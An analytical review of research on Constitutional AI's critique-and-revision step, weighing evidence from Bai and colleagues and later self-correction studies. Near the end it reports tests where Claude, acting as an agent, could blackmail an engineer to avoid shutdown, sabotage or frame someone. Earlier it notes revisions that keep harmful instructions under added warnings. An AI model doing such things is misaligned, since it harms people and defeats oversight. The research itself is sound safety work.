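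A revision can also acknowledge a critique without acting on it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) studies systems in which one model solves maths problems and another reviews its work. Requiring the solver to acknowledge the reviewer's advice raised the measured rate of neglected advice from 48.8% to 79.2% and lowered the share of problems solved from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could satisfy the requirement by mentioning the advice without changing its solution.

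A revision may add warnings to a harmful answer, repeating words from the critique such as "illegal" and "dangerous", but leave the harmful instructions in place. A judge who checks whether the revision reflects the critique's language would count this as a success, so the judge should check whether the criticised content is gone.

A revision sometimes fails partly because of the critique. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026), a study of models that edit code for diagrams, found that correct feedback could fail because it was imprecise or gave no direction. The models misunderstood some feedback, applied some only in part and neglected some. The wifi critique is correct, but it names two harms without proposing a change. The revision request has to supply the direction, so when such a revision turns out well, it is hard to know how much the critique contributed.

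### Why rising scores are not enough

Bai and colleagues didn't measure whether revisions follow their critiques. Their main evidence on repeated revision is preference-model scores, which rose with every round for harmlessness and fell for helpfulness. Scores from a third preference model, trained on people's choices about both helpfulness and harmlessness, also rose with every round.

This is decent evidence that the revisions became less harmful on average, but not that they carried out the critiques. The preference models aren't given the critiques. If the reviser ignored every critique and made each answer a little more cautious than the last, harmlessness would still rise and helpfulness would still fall. One way to check would be to give the reviser critiques written for other drafts. If harmlessness rose as much as before, the match between a critique and its draft would explain none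 of the improvement.

An average can also rise while many answers get worse. If 80 answers in 100 gain a point and the other 20 lose one, the average goes up by 0.6. The published curves don't separate the two groups.

The fall in helpfulness is also ambiguous. On a red-team prompt, the most "helpful" answer may be the one that explains how to steal, so a lower score could mean either that the revision no longer gives such help or that it lost harmless and useful content. A break rate would measure the second effect.

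Bai and colleagues warn that high harmlessness scores are less reliable, which further weakens the evidence for the later rounds. The third and fourth revisions have the highest scores, and their gains are also the hardest to see by reading samples.

Hugging Face's public conversations would allow a more direct count. A judge could mark each critique as approving or faulting the draft, and a simple text comparison would then show how often the model rewrote a draft it had just approved. For the faulted drafts, the judge would need to identify the criticised content and check whether it remains in the revision.

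## Does writing a critique first make the revision better?

Bai and colleagues tested this in a short part of *Constitutional AI* headed "Are Critiques Necessary?". They had models of several sizes revise answers both after writing a critique and directly, without one. A single preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons for harmlessness, scored all the revisions, so a difference between small and large models can't come from a change of scorer.

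They describe the result in three places, and the descriptions don't quite agree:

| Where | What Bai and colleagues write |
|---|---|
| Introduction | "Generating critiques improves harmlessness compared to simply generating revisions directly" |
| Caption of the chart | Critiqued revisions generally score higher for smaller models. For larger models the two kinds perform similarly, "though critiques are always slightly better" |
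| Discussion of the result | Critiqued revisions score better for small models, but critiques make no noticeable difference for large ones |

The claims in the introduction, caption and discussion can all be true if critiques clearly help small models and help large models only slightly. The introduction doesn't distinguish between model sizes, so it makes the finding sound stronger than it is. The caption and discussion differ only in whether they mention the slight gain for large models.

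Bai and colleagues plot the scores but don't state the size of the gap in the text or mention a significance test. If the gap for a large model were 0.1 points (an invented figure), the formula that turns score differences into predicted choices would give a 52.5% chance that people prefer the critiqued revision. That effect could be real, but it is probably too small to notice by reading samples. The gap is in the same direction for every large model, which is some evidence that it is real. But the scorer was the same each time, so a slight bias toward, say, longer revisions would also show up at every size.

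The benefit for small models is more surprising, since their critiques were probably even less accurate than the large model's. Perhaps a critique doesn't need to be accurate to help. If a small model tends to lose track of the revision request, a sentence calling the draft harmful and illegal may be enough to keep it on the subject. Giving small models critiques written for other drafts would show whether they benefit from the extra text alone or need criticism of the draft itself.

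### Do the reasons for keeping critiques hold up?

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques anyway, hoping that they would make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it uncover subtle harms.

The ablation casts some doubt on the claim about transparency. A critique explains a revision only if it helped produce it, and large models wrote about equally harmless revisions without one. The reasons in a critique may therefore have had little effect on the revision, and because critiques are often inaccurate, they may also misdescribe the draft.

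This doesn't prove that the large models ignored their critiques, because a critique can be redundant without being irrelevant, as in the invented two-by-two example. Critiques are also useful to developers even when they don't explain the revision. In Naik's example, the model wrote that it had no direct evidence of misogyny in an answer about stealing an iPhone. A developer could search the critiques for such statements to find drafts that were paired with an unsuitable principle, and remove those drafts from the training data.

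The claim about subtle harms is more promising, but the ablation tests it poorly. Most red-team prompts ask for something obviously bad, so a benefit limited to a few difficult prompts would not show up in the average score. Bai and colleagues provide better evidence from 438 comparison questions, which tested whether models could pick the better of two answers. Larger models chose significantly better when they wrote out their reasoning first, and averaging over five pieces of reasoning gave a further small improvement.

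In that experiment, writing first helped the large models, whereas in the ablation it helped the small ones. The tasks may explain the difference. A model that picks between two answers without reasoning has to commit immediately, while a model that revises directly writes a whole new answer after a request that usually names the fault, so it has less need to write something first. Large models may also have scored near the top of the range with either kind of revision, and Bai and colleagues trust the scores less there.

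### What the ablation leaves open

Skipping the critique doesn't remove the principle, because the revision request usually names the same faults as the critique request. The few pairs in which the two requests differ, such as the one about baiting, would make a stricter test. In those pairs, the critique can give the reviser information it wouldn't otherwise have, so results for each pair might show a benefit that isn't visible in the average.

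Bai and colleagues also don't say whether the five worked examples, which normally contain critiques, kept them when the model revised directly. If the critiques were removed, the two conditions differed in their examples as well as in whether the model wrote a critique, and if they were kept, the model had to skip a step that every example included.

No people compared the two kinds of revision. A preference model scored them, and its scores may not reflect the qualities that a critique adds. Bai and colleagues suspect that the human comparisons trained their preference models to reward evasive answers. When they tested the finished CAI models, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. If a direct revision said "I can't help with that" and a critiqued revision explained that entering someone's network invades their privacy, the preference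 model might score them equally, while people following the newer instructions would choose the explanation.

The revisions are also only training data, and Bai and colleagues report no model trained on direct revisions. They already trained separate versions of SL-CAI on revisions up to the first, second, third and fourth round, and crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons between 24 versions of their models. One more model, trained on direct revisions, would have shown whether the small differences in score grow or vanish in training.

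*Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* reports a similar comparison in the reinforcement learning stage, where one model judges pairs of answers. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, the final assistant seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than when the judge didn't. This is weak evidence for writing out reasoning before a judgement, and little evidence about critiques, because the judge chooses between finished answers and doesn't rewrite them.

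*Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) compares three training sets built from about 10,000 problems, with identical student answers and corrected answers but different critiques. In one set the critiques identified the student's actual error, in another they came from unrelated problems, and in the third they were all the same sentence saying that the answer was incorrect. The three resulting models scored 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.7% on GSM8K, a test of school maths word problems. The researchers think the model had little room to improve, since it had already scored 85.3% before the training, so the similar scores are not evidence that critiques are useless. The design would still suit CAI, where the same drafts and revisions could be paired with matching, mismatched and generic critiques.

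### Specific feedback in Self-Refine

An early comparison of different kinds of feedback comes from Madaan and colleagues (2023), who introduced the Self-Refine technique. In one experiment, they replaced the model's usual specific feedback on its own answer with generic feedback, or left the feedback out altogether. The scores are percentages, and each task has its own measure:

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
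|---|---|---|---|
| Making a program faster | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing an acronym | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

Specific feedback did best on every task, but only the sentiment task depended heavily on it. On the other two, generic feedback scored within 2.5 points of specific feedback.

Direct revision in CAI is closer to the generic feedback in the middle column than to the last column. The revision request specifies what kind of fault to remove, much as generic feedback does, but doesn't point to a sentence in the draft. On that reading, two of the three tasks fit Bai and colleagues' finding that more specific text gives large models a small advantage. The models date from early 2023 and none of the tasks involves harm, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest. Another group has criticised Self-Refine for starting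 from weak first answers.

### How good could the first draft have been?

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024. They argue that many experiments make self-correction look more effective than it is, because the first answer comes from a poor prompt. For example, if a researcher asks a model for a story and then tells it to keep the story under 100 words, a shorter second version shows that the model can follow a new instruction, but not that it can find mistakes in its own best work.

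They propose starting from the "best-possible initial response", an answer written with all the information that the correction step can use. If the reviser has web search or an instruction, the model that writes the draft should have it too. They call experiments that meet this condition fair and the others unfair.

They list the CAI revisions among the unfair comparisons because nobody told the model to avoid harm when it wrote the draft. They also list Self-Refine, for a more obvious reason. For some tasks, its prompts for the first answer contained unsuitable instructions or wrong examples, while its correction prompts were sound. That inflates the gain over the first answer, and may also inflate the value of specific feedback, which can supply instructions that the first prompt lacked.

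Kamoi and colleagues conclude that no major study with a fair design shows models correcting themselves on general tasks with only their own feedback. They make an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name separately, and it is easy to check whether a sentence contains five required words. They identify the feedback as the main weakness, because models usually revise well when the feedback is reliable. This agrees with Bai and colleagues' remark about inaccurate critiques. Kamoi and colleagues recommend measuring the quality of feedback directly instead of only scoring the final answers.

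"Unfair" is a technical term here. Bai and colleagues wanted harmless answers for training, not evidence that a model can improve its best work, and a helpful-only model reliably produces drafts that need revising. Kamoi and colleagues accept such designs when the question is whether the final answers are better than those from other methods. In that case, though, they require a comparison with strong alternatives that use similar amounts of compute, and CAI lacks one.

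An alternative is to give the model the principle before it writes the first draft. The program would put an instruction such as "avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content" ahead of the question about the neighbour's wifi, and save the answer as a training example. With four rounds, CAI generates nine texts for each red-team prompt: a draft, four critiques and four revisions. Direct revision generates five, and the alternative generates one. A developer could therefore generate nine answers with the principle in the prompt, as many texts as CAI generates, and have a model pick the best. Kamoi and colleagues recommend this kind of baseline, which they call generate-and-rank.

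To find out what the critique contributes, a researcher would start from a draft written with the principle and compare three continuations:

- keep the draft as it is
- revise it directly
- write a critique and then revise it

The gap between the first two would show the value of a second attempt, and the gap between the last two would show the value of the critique. Revision as a whole would probably improve on this baseline less than it improved on the drafts in CAI, because the draft would already avoid the obvious harms. The critique itself might help more, because the remaining faults would be subtler, and Bai and colleagues hoped critiques would help with subtle faults.

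Starting from a bad draft may still have advantages. A helpful-only model that reads "avoid illegal content" before a question about hacking may simply refuse, and Bai and colleagues wanted to avoid curt refusals. A draft that recommends VeryEasyHack gives the model something specific to criticize. Bai and colleagues found that revisions were rarely evasive, but without a condition in which the model reads the principle before answering, we can't tell whether the bad draft is the reason.

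### Moral self-correction without a critique

Three studies led by Guangliang Liu at Michigan State University come closer to the fair baseline, though they weren't designed to provide it. They examine moral self-correction, in which a researcher tells a model to avoid bias or toxic language, then repeats a similar instruction after each answer. In the basic version, the model revises its earlier answer in each later round without writing a critique. The first instruction accompanies the original question, so the model already has the principle when it writes its first answer.

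Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, tested Mistral 7B on three benchmarks. In BBQ, the model reads an ambiguous story and should answer that it can't tell which person did something. In Winogender, it chooses a pronoun for someone in a given job. In RealToxicity, it continues a piece of text, and software scores the continuation for toxicity. The model did better on all three with self-correction instructions than without them.

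On the multiple-choice tests, the model reached its best performance in the first round and did not improve over four more, so stating the principle at the start achieved everything that revision could. When the model was writing text, toxicity kept falling over several rounds, so direct revision improved on a draft written with the principle already stated.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern across six tasks. They used Zephyr-7B, a fine-tuned version of Mistral, for the text tasks and GPT-4 for the two image tasks. Repeated instructions always beat no instructions, but the gains levelled off, within about six rounds for toxicity. On social bias and resisting jailbreaks, the first round was already the best.

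#### Reasoning first, and feedback from a stronger model

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, added conditions that resemble critiques. In some, the model wrote out its reasoning before each answer. In others, a larger DeepSeek model commented on the answers. They ran Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the small reasoning model that Chacón Menke and Tan also used. The table shows Mistral's results after the last round. The right-hand column is an unweighted average over the eleven categories of bias.

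| Condition | Toxicity (lower is better) | Unbiased answers on BBQ |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0.053 | 82.9% |
| Instruction only | 0.043 | 95.0% |
| Instruction, with reasoning first | 0.043 | 98.9% |
| Feedback from a larger model | 0.022 | 99.2% |
| Feedback from a larger model, with reasoning first | 0.029 | 99.3% |

Reasoning first did not change the toxicity of the revisions. This experiment is the closest to a repeat of the 2022 ablation on an open model, and it did not show the benefit that Bai and colleagues saw for small models. But the two experiments differ a good deal. Free reasoning isn't a critique of a draft, and Mistral's toxicity score was already so low without any instruction that there was little left to remove.

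On bias, reasoning first helped in ten of the eleven categories, all except religion. Part of the gain could come from the extra turns, since the model took ten turns with written reasoning and five without.

Feedback from the larger model cut toxicity by more than half. That fits Kamoi and colleagues' view that models revise well when the feedback is good but struggle to write good feedback themselves. Adding Mistral's own reasoning to this feedback raised toxicity slightly, from 0.022 to 0.029. Liu, Qi and colleagues measured how strongly each text affected the model's output and found that Mistral relied more on its own reasoning than on the outside feedback. The small DeepSeek model showed clearer conflicts between the two. If the same holds for CAI, a model's own weak critique could interfere with better guidance.

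#### Can a model remove toxicity that it doesn't recognise?

Liu, Qi and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise the less toxic of two answers taken at random from the same sequence of revisions. Mistral chose correctly less often than its revisions reduced toxicity, under every method they tried. They conclude that a model can correct its answers without necessarily recognising which are less toxic. On BBQ, they asked the model to name the stereotyped group in the story, and self-correction made it worse at this for four of the six types of bias they tested.

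Comparing the revision success rate with the harm recognition rate does not settle whether a CAI model can revise well without recognising harm. If it could, its critiques would be the weak part of the method and direct revision would make more sense. But the success rate compares the first answer with the last, where the difference should be largest, while the recognition test uses two random answers, which may be nearly identical once the revisions have levelled off. A careful human reader could fail that test too. The test also requires a much finer judgement than a CAI critic usually has to make about a first draft.

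The 2024 study with Mao looked inside Mistral for signs that it recognizes toxic text. The team used a simple classifier, trained on labelled comments, to measure how closely the model's internal activity resembled toxic text. On a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better, the score from the 23rd layer on was about 1.03 without instructions and 0.98 at best with them. The team therefore calls self-correction "superficial", meaning that the model finds a shortcut to better output while its internal representation of the toxic material hardly changes.

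They also read the revisions for 300 randomly chosen prompts. In 87% of cases, Mistral kept the toxic phrase and added harmless text after it. Their example is a news item about a footballer suspended for calling the Swedish team "a bunch of cowards". In the second round the model adds that many people found the remark insensitive, and in the third it comments on the effects of her behaviour, but both revisions keep the phrase.

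Chacón Menke and Tan saw the same failure in Llama 3.1. It is worrying for CAI because added text can lower an average toxicity score while the harmful part remains. A critique that named the phrase might help, but these experiments don't test that because the instructions were general. The example is weak, though. The insult is the reason for the suspension, so a news report has good cause to keep it, whereas a revision should delete instructions for breaking into a network.

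The evidence from inside the model is weaker still. In one version of the bias test, Liu and Mao's team put the correct answer in the instruction. Mistral then answered every question correctly, yet the internal measure of bias stayed well above its minimum. A small change in that measure therefore doesn't show that an improvement was fake.

The claim that models can't use outside comments has a similar problem. On the toxicity task, Liu, Qi and colleagues removed the comments from the model's input, and their internal measure didn't change. But the comments had cut the toxicity of the answers by more than half, so the measure must have missed some of the comments' effect.

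The best reply to the "superficial" verdict is that the revisions still improve, as the 2025 study shows on several tasks. In the same study, Liu, Mao and colleagues inserted immoral instructions in the second, fifth and eighth rounds of a detoxification run. The internal measure of toxicity rose immediately each time, whatever the model had read before. The latest instruction therefore has a strong effect, which fits the idea that the revision request in CAI can steer the model without a critique. However, this evidence is limited because they measured toxicity from the model's internal activity.

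For training data, the quality of the revisions matters more than whether the critiques correctly identify the faults. But a developer who reads the critiques to learn why an answer changed also needs them to be correct.

### Newer models and the fair baseline

Most recent work measures the effects of critique and revision together. *Statutory AI* (2026), which proposes an alternative based on legal norms, ran the original method's four loops of critique and revision on chatbots' answers without any training. According to both of its AI judges, the rate of vulnerable answers fell by at least 42 percentage points, compared with at least 52 for the alternative. The 42-point figure compares the first output with the last, so it combines the effects of the principles, the critiques and the extra attempts.

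In *Reflect*, Bell and colleagues used a stronger baseline by giving each model the whole list of principles before it wrote its first answer, as Kamoi and colleagues recommend. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 judged that an answer violated a principle, on 500 prompts for each list.

| Model | Twelve principles: first answer | Twelve principles: after revision | Ten principles: first answer | Ten principles: after revision |
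|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 47.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 7.7% |

Critique and revision can improve a draft even when the model already had the principles while writing it, sometimes by a lot. Mean ratings don't fully reflect the improvement. On the first list, GPT-4.1 mini's mean rating rose by only 0.1 on a five-point scale, while its violations fell by more than half.

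Bell and colleagues think the gains arise because models are better at noticing a violation than at avoiding one. Kamoi and colleagues accept this idea only for tasks that are easy to check, and some of the principles in *Reflect* seem easy to check. One asks for "a historical parallel from a non-Western context". A model can easily forget this request while writing a long answer and then have no trouble noticing that the parallel is missing. Bell and colleagues chose unusual principles to make the task harder for models trained on ordinary safety.

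The gain almost disappeared with the familiar principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. GPT-4.1 mini's violation rate was 0.27% for the first answer and 0.20% after *Reflect*. A version of Self-Refine adapted to the principles did worse than the first answer, at 0.60% after one cycle and 0.53% after the full process. If each of 500 answers received three ratings, these rates come to 4, 3, 9 and 8 violations in 1,500, which is far too few to rank the methods. They suggest that a well-trained model with the usual principles in its instructions has little left to correct. CAI's helpful-only model hasn't had that training, so CAI probably falls between the two cases.

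In *Reflect*, the model writes a critique and then a revision in one pass. Bell and colleagues call this order crucial because the model can use the critique while writing the revision, whereas a critique written afterwards could only justify what the model had already done. This is a sound argument about how these models generate text, but the main comparison doesn't test it, because the revised answers had both a critique and a second attempt, and the baseline had neither.

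The same group later trained models to do all this while they answer. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell and colleagues compared five trained models with their untrained versions, using principles that the models hadn't seen in training. An AI judge preferred the trained models' final answers 82.5% to 94.7% of the time over those from an untrained model with the principles in its instructions, and 66.8% to 86.9% of the time over those from an untrained model prompted to critique and revise. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, these results show that the trained system beats the alternatives, but not that the critique improves the trained model's own best draft, because the draft in the comparison came from a model without the training.

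Part of the advantage came from revising more often, so Bell and colleagues also looked only at cases where both versions had revised. The trained model's win rate then ranged from 55.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo to 82.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu. For two of the five models, both Olmo, the result was compatible with a tie. The quality of the critique and revision therefore seems to matter for some models, but the training changed both steps at once, so we can't tell from these results which of them improved.

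There seems to be no published ablation that removes only the critique from a current reasoning model's revision, though a laboratory may have run one internally. Such a test would be harder to run than in 2022 because a reasoning model usually reasons before it answers, and may critique the response in that reasoning even when asked only to revise it. The conditions with and without a critique request would then be almost the same.

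Bell and colleagues' trained models offer a way around this because they write the draft, the reasoning and the final answer as separate parts of one output, with markers around the critique. A researcher could remove the critique, or replace it with one from another draft, and have the model continue to the final answer. If the model did worse without a critique, the unfamiliar format might be the cause, since the model has always written a critique before revising. Using a critique from another draft avoids that problem because it changes only the content.

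## How much of the principle reaches the trained model?

At the end of the supervised stage, Bai and colleagues paired each red-team prompt with its revised answers, leaving out the draft, the critique, and the requests for critique and revision. The model fine-tuned on these pairs learned to predict a revised answer from the prompt alone, so a principle could influence it only through patterns in the revisions.

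Some of the critique's reasons stay in the training data because the revision repeats them. In the wifi example, both the critique and the revision mention privacy, so a model trained on that revision can learn to give the reason. If the revision had been a bare refusal, the reason would have been discarded with the critique.

In its 2023 post on Claude's principles, Anthropic wrote that the model "sees each principle many times during training". Going by the published method, this is true of the models that write critiques and compare answers, but the model that learns from the revisions is not shown any principles.

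### Averaging over sixteen principles

Fine-tuning makes the revisions in the training data as probable as possible. Let $q_k(r \mid x)$ be the probability that the first round produces revision $r$ for prompt $x$ when the program draws pair $k$. If the program draws all sixteen pairs equally often, and the training examples don't record which one it drew, a model with enough data would approach the average:

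$$P(r \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} q_k(r \mid x)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of the revisions written under the children pair avoid mentioning crime, compared with 5% under each of the other fifteen pairs. The trained model would avoid the subject about 8% of the time, compared with 5% without the children pair. The 55-point difference between principles shrinks to about 3 points in the model. If the eight general pairs had the 60% rate instead, the model would avoid the subject about a third of the time. Averaging therefore favours tendencies that the general pairs share.

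Repeated revision reduces this dilution a little, because each rewrite starts from the last one. About 15% of the revisions from all four rounds come after at least one draw of the children pair, compared with 6% of those from the first round. But a later revision can undo an earlier one. In the shoplifting run, the third revision put the illegality of theft first, and the fourth removed every reference to the law. Both are training examples for the same question, and neither includes the reason they differ.

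Dilution matters less when several pairs cover the same harm. The misogyny pair and some of the general pairs are all meant to remove sexist content, so their revisions should agree and the model probably learns the behaviour well. But a researcher couldn't tell from the model's answers whether one particular pair caused the behaviour, and would have to train a second model without that pair to find out.

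Bai and colleagues considered averaging across principles an advantage, at least in the reinforcement learning stage. Labelling answers with sixteen principles gave them a notably more robust preference model than using the same principle for every label. Anthropic's 2023 post adds that one broad principle worked remarkably well, while much longer and more specific ones tended to generalise worse. These observations are informal and lack figures, but they suggest that Anthropic cared more about making the assistant generally harmless than about making each principle visible in the result. A developer who adds one narrow principle and expects to notice it in the model has more reason to worry about averaging.

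### How crowdworkers rated SL-CAI

Crowdworkers compared the finished models' answers in conversation, 10,274 times for helpfulness and 8,135 times for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues converted the choices into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a 100-point lead predicts winning about 64% of comparisons. They plot the scores and describe the order in words:

| SL-CAI compared with | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
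|---|---|---|
| The pre-trained model | Better | Better |
| The helpful-only model | Worse | Better |
| A model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm | Worse | Worse |

The second row is the most informative because the helpful-only model wrote the revisions. That model could already write harmless answers when asked to, and fine-tuning made such answers more of a default. However, SL-CAI was also less helpful, and a less helpful model is worse at helping people do harm. SL-CAI scored better than the pre-trained model on both measures, which suggests that lower helpfulness isn't the whole explanation, but the training data also included ordinary helpful answers, which complicates that comparison.

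A better control would be a model fine-tuned on the same prompts and helpful answers, but with the original drafts in place of the revisions. Comparing its harmlessness score with SL-CAI's would show how much of SL-CAI's improvement came from revising the answers. Bai and colleagues don't report such a model. Even that comparison wouldn't measure the effect of particular principles, because the crowdworkers judged harm in general.

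The last row of the table looks worse for SL-CAI once the workers' instructions are considered. They were told to favour thoughtful answers over evasive ones, which Bai and colleagues suspect lowered the score of the model trained on human labels, yet SL-CAI was still the more harmful of the two. But the model trained on human labels had also gone through reinforcement learning, and SL-CAI hadn't. After reinforcement learning, the CAI models were significantly more harmless than either of these models. Bai and colleagues describe the main purpose of the supervised stage as shifting the model's answers in the right direction so that the later stage has less to explore, so they didn't expect the supervised stage to be enough by itself.

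Bai and colleagues trained four versions of SL-CAI, called SL-CAI-1 to SL-CAI-4, on one to four rounds of revisions, but they give no scores where they describe them. Comparing the versions would be useful because each revision used for SL-CAI-1 reflects one principle, while the fourth-round revisions used for SL-CAI-4 can reflect four. But the comparison would be hard to interpret. If every version used the same helpful answers, revisions would make up about 40% of the data for SL-CAI-1 and 73% for SL-CAI-4, so later versions might be more harmless simply because helpful answers made up a smaller share of their data.

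The clearest sign in *Constitutional AI* that a principle's wording affects the trained model comes from the reinforcement learning stage. Models trained for too long became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to red-team prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction and accusation, and the models seemed to improve, which they judged by reading answers. The new wording affected the trained model through a preference model, not through revised answers.

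### What a small model copied from its revisions

A model also learns patterns from the revisions that aren't in any principle. *Constitution or Collapse?* gives an example from Llama 3-8B. Xue Zhang, its author, first trained the model to follow instructions, then had it answer red-team questions from Anthropic's public data, criticise its answers and revise them. Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 questions and their final revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, GPT-4o chose the more harmless answer in each pair according to a principle, and Zhang trained the model on about 5,000 of those choices with DPO.

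| Measure | Before CAI | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on HeX-PHI, a set of harmful requests | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first question (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, follow-up question | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Attack success fell by 40.8% (29 percentage points), and average helpfulness fell by 9.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 40.8% figure to MT-Bench, but its results give it for HeX-PHI. The model still complied with more than four in ten harmful requests. Zhang didn't test the model between the two stages, so the effect of the revisions can't be separated from the effect of GPT-4o's choices. The supervised data seem to have lacked the ordinary helpful answers that Bai and colleagues mixed in, which could explain some of the lost helpfulness.

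About four-fifths of that loss came from the follow-up questions. One possible cause is the fault that gave the paper its title. The finished model sometimes ended an answer by thanking the user and wishing them a great day, then kept repeating the same few sentences. Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the final revisions in the supervised data and concluded that the model had overfitted to the repetition. If the first answer ended this way, the repeated text would still be in the model's context when it answered the follow-up.

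None of Anthropic's sixteen pairs asks for emojis or polite farewells. The model that wrote the revisions added them, and the fine-tuned model had no way to tell them apart from the changes that applied a principle. Zhang's diagnosis is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by retraining without the emojis. It also doesn't test other common causes of endless output, such as training examples without a proper stop marker. Zhang also concludes that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, which is a lot to infer from testing one model size.

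A follow-up by Zhang, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a solo final project for a Stanford course, tried to fix this problem by having GPT-4o-mini clean the data. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, repeated sentences, stray foreign characters and cut-off endings, and was told to keep each answer's meaning and never make it more or less willing to help. Zhang cleaned the revisions before fine-tuning, and also cleaned the pairs of answers before GPT-4o judged them, in case the fine-tuned model had reintroduced the noise.

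Training went smoothly, and in the DPO stage the share of pairs in which the model favoured the chosen answer rose from 32% to 68%. Zhang describes the result as free of collapse, but the training curves can't establish that, because they show whether the model is learning to prefer the chosen answers, not how its own answers end. Zhang notes that the curves match the healthy part of those from the earlier run, but that run produced the repeating model. The project includes code to measure repetition, helpfulness and attack success on new prompts, but Zhang hadn't yet run those tests. The project also lacks a version trained the same way on uncleaned data. It is unreviewed coursework that shows the cleaning is practical but leaves open whether it works.

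### Training on the critiques instead

CAI throws away the critiques, but another method trains on them directly. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, gave a model a question and a possibly wrong answer, and trained it to write a critique of that answer. With $x$ for the question, $y$ for the answer and $c$ for the critique, the two objectives are:

$$\text{CAI: maximise } \log P(r \mid x) \qquad \text{Critique Fine-Tuning: maximise } \log P(c \mid x, y)$$

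GPT-4o wrote critiques for 50,000 questions, mostly on maths and science. For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained the same models on the original answers, on answers GPT-4o had checked, and on answers GPT-4o had written. All the models then answered test questions without writing a critique. The table gives average accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | No further training | Best result from training on answers | Training on critiques |
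|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

Critiques tend to be longer than answers, so the models might have benefited from the extra text. But when Wang and colleagues used only critiques of about the same length as ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.2%. The critiques also didn't need to be perfect. The researchers read 50 of them and found mistakes in roughly 20%, which is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%. Critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave 52.0%, so accuracy seems to have mattered somewhat.

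These results suggest that CAI may discard useful training material. But GPT-4o was a much stronger critic than the 7-billion-parameter models trained on its critiques, whereas in CAI the same model writes the draft and the critique. When Wang and colleagues had their models criticise and refine their own answers at test time, the models did worse than when they answered directly, because they overlooked errors or flagged correct solutions. A model could also learn to explain why advice on theft is harmful and still give the advice.

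For CAI, the equivalent would be to train on the prompt, the draft and the critique request, with the critique as the target. The principle would then be part of the training input, so a researcher could run a swap test on the trained model by changing the principle in the request and checking whether the critique changed to match. Bell and colleagues come close to this. They trained models to criticise and revise while in use, and those models receive a list of principles with each question.

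### How Anthropic uses its constitution now

Anthropic has moved towards putting more of the principles, and more of the reasons for them, into the training data. When it published its new constitution in January 2026, Anthropic said it uses the document at various stages of training. Claude uses the constitution to write material that teaches its content, conversations where it might be relevant, and responses in line with its values, and also to rank possible responses. The ranking resembles the second stage of the 2022 method. The responses could come from something like the first stage, but Anthropic didn't mention critique or revision in the announcement.

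Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, give more detail. They wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional tests where it acts as an agent and can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. One of their training sets consists of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude produced it in roughly these steps:

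1. Starting from sections of the constitution, Claude writes scenarios, drafts the user's messages and then improves them.
2. Claude answers each message with an extra instruction that includes a relevant part of the constitution.
3. A new instance of Claude reads the conversation beside the relevant section and rewrites the answer to fit it as closely as possible.

Kutasov and colleagues' last step is a revision against a written principle, and it accounted for most of the drop in misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests before training and in about 1% after training on the full dataset. When they left out the revision step, the rate was 19%.

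This is probably the best published evidence that revising answers against a written text can change a trained model. It also comes close to the fair baseline that Kamoi and colleagues recommend, because Claude already had part of the constitution when it wrote the first answer. But the ablation removes the second attempt, the fresh instance and the section of the constitution at once. Kutasov and colleagues don't report a version in which Claude rewrote the answers with an unrelated section or with none, so we don't know how much of the effect comes from the constitution. The tests also measure blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, which are very different from the harmful chat requests in CAI.

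The order of the steps also differs from the 2022 method. Here the scenario comes from the constitution, which avoids the mismatch between prompt and principle that Naik's contextual version of CAI was meant to fix afterward.

Another experiment shows why it matters whether reasons remain in the answer. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in situations similar to the tests, which reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new examples with extra instructions about ethics and removed the instructions before training, much as CAI removes the principle. The instructions could still affect training through the new answers, which were more likely to discuss values openly, and the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

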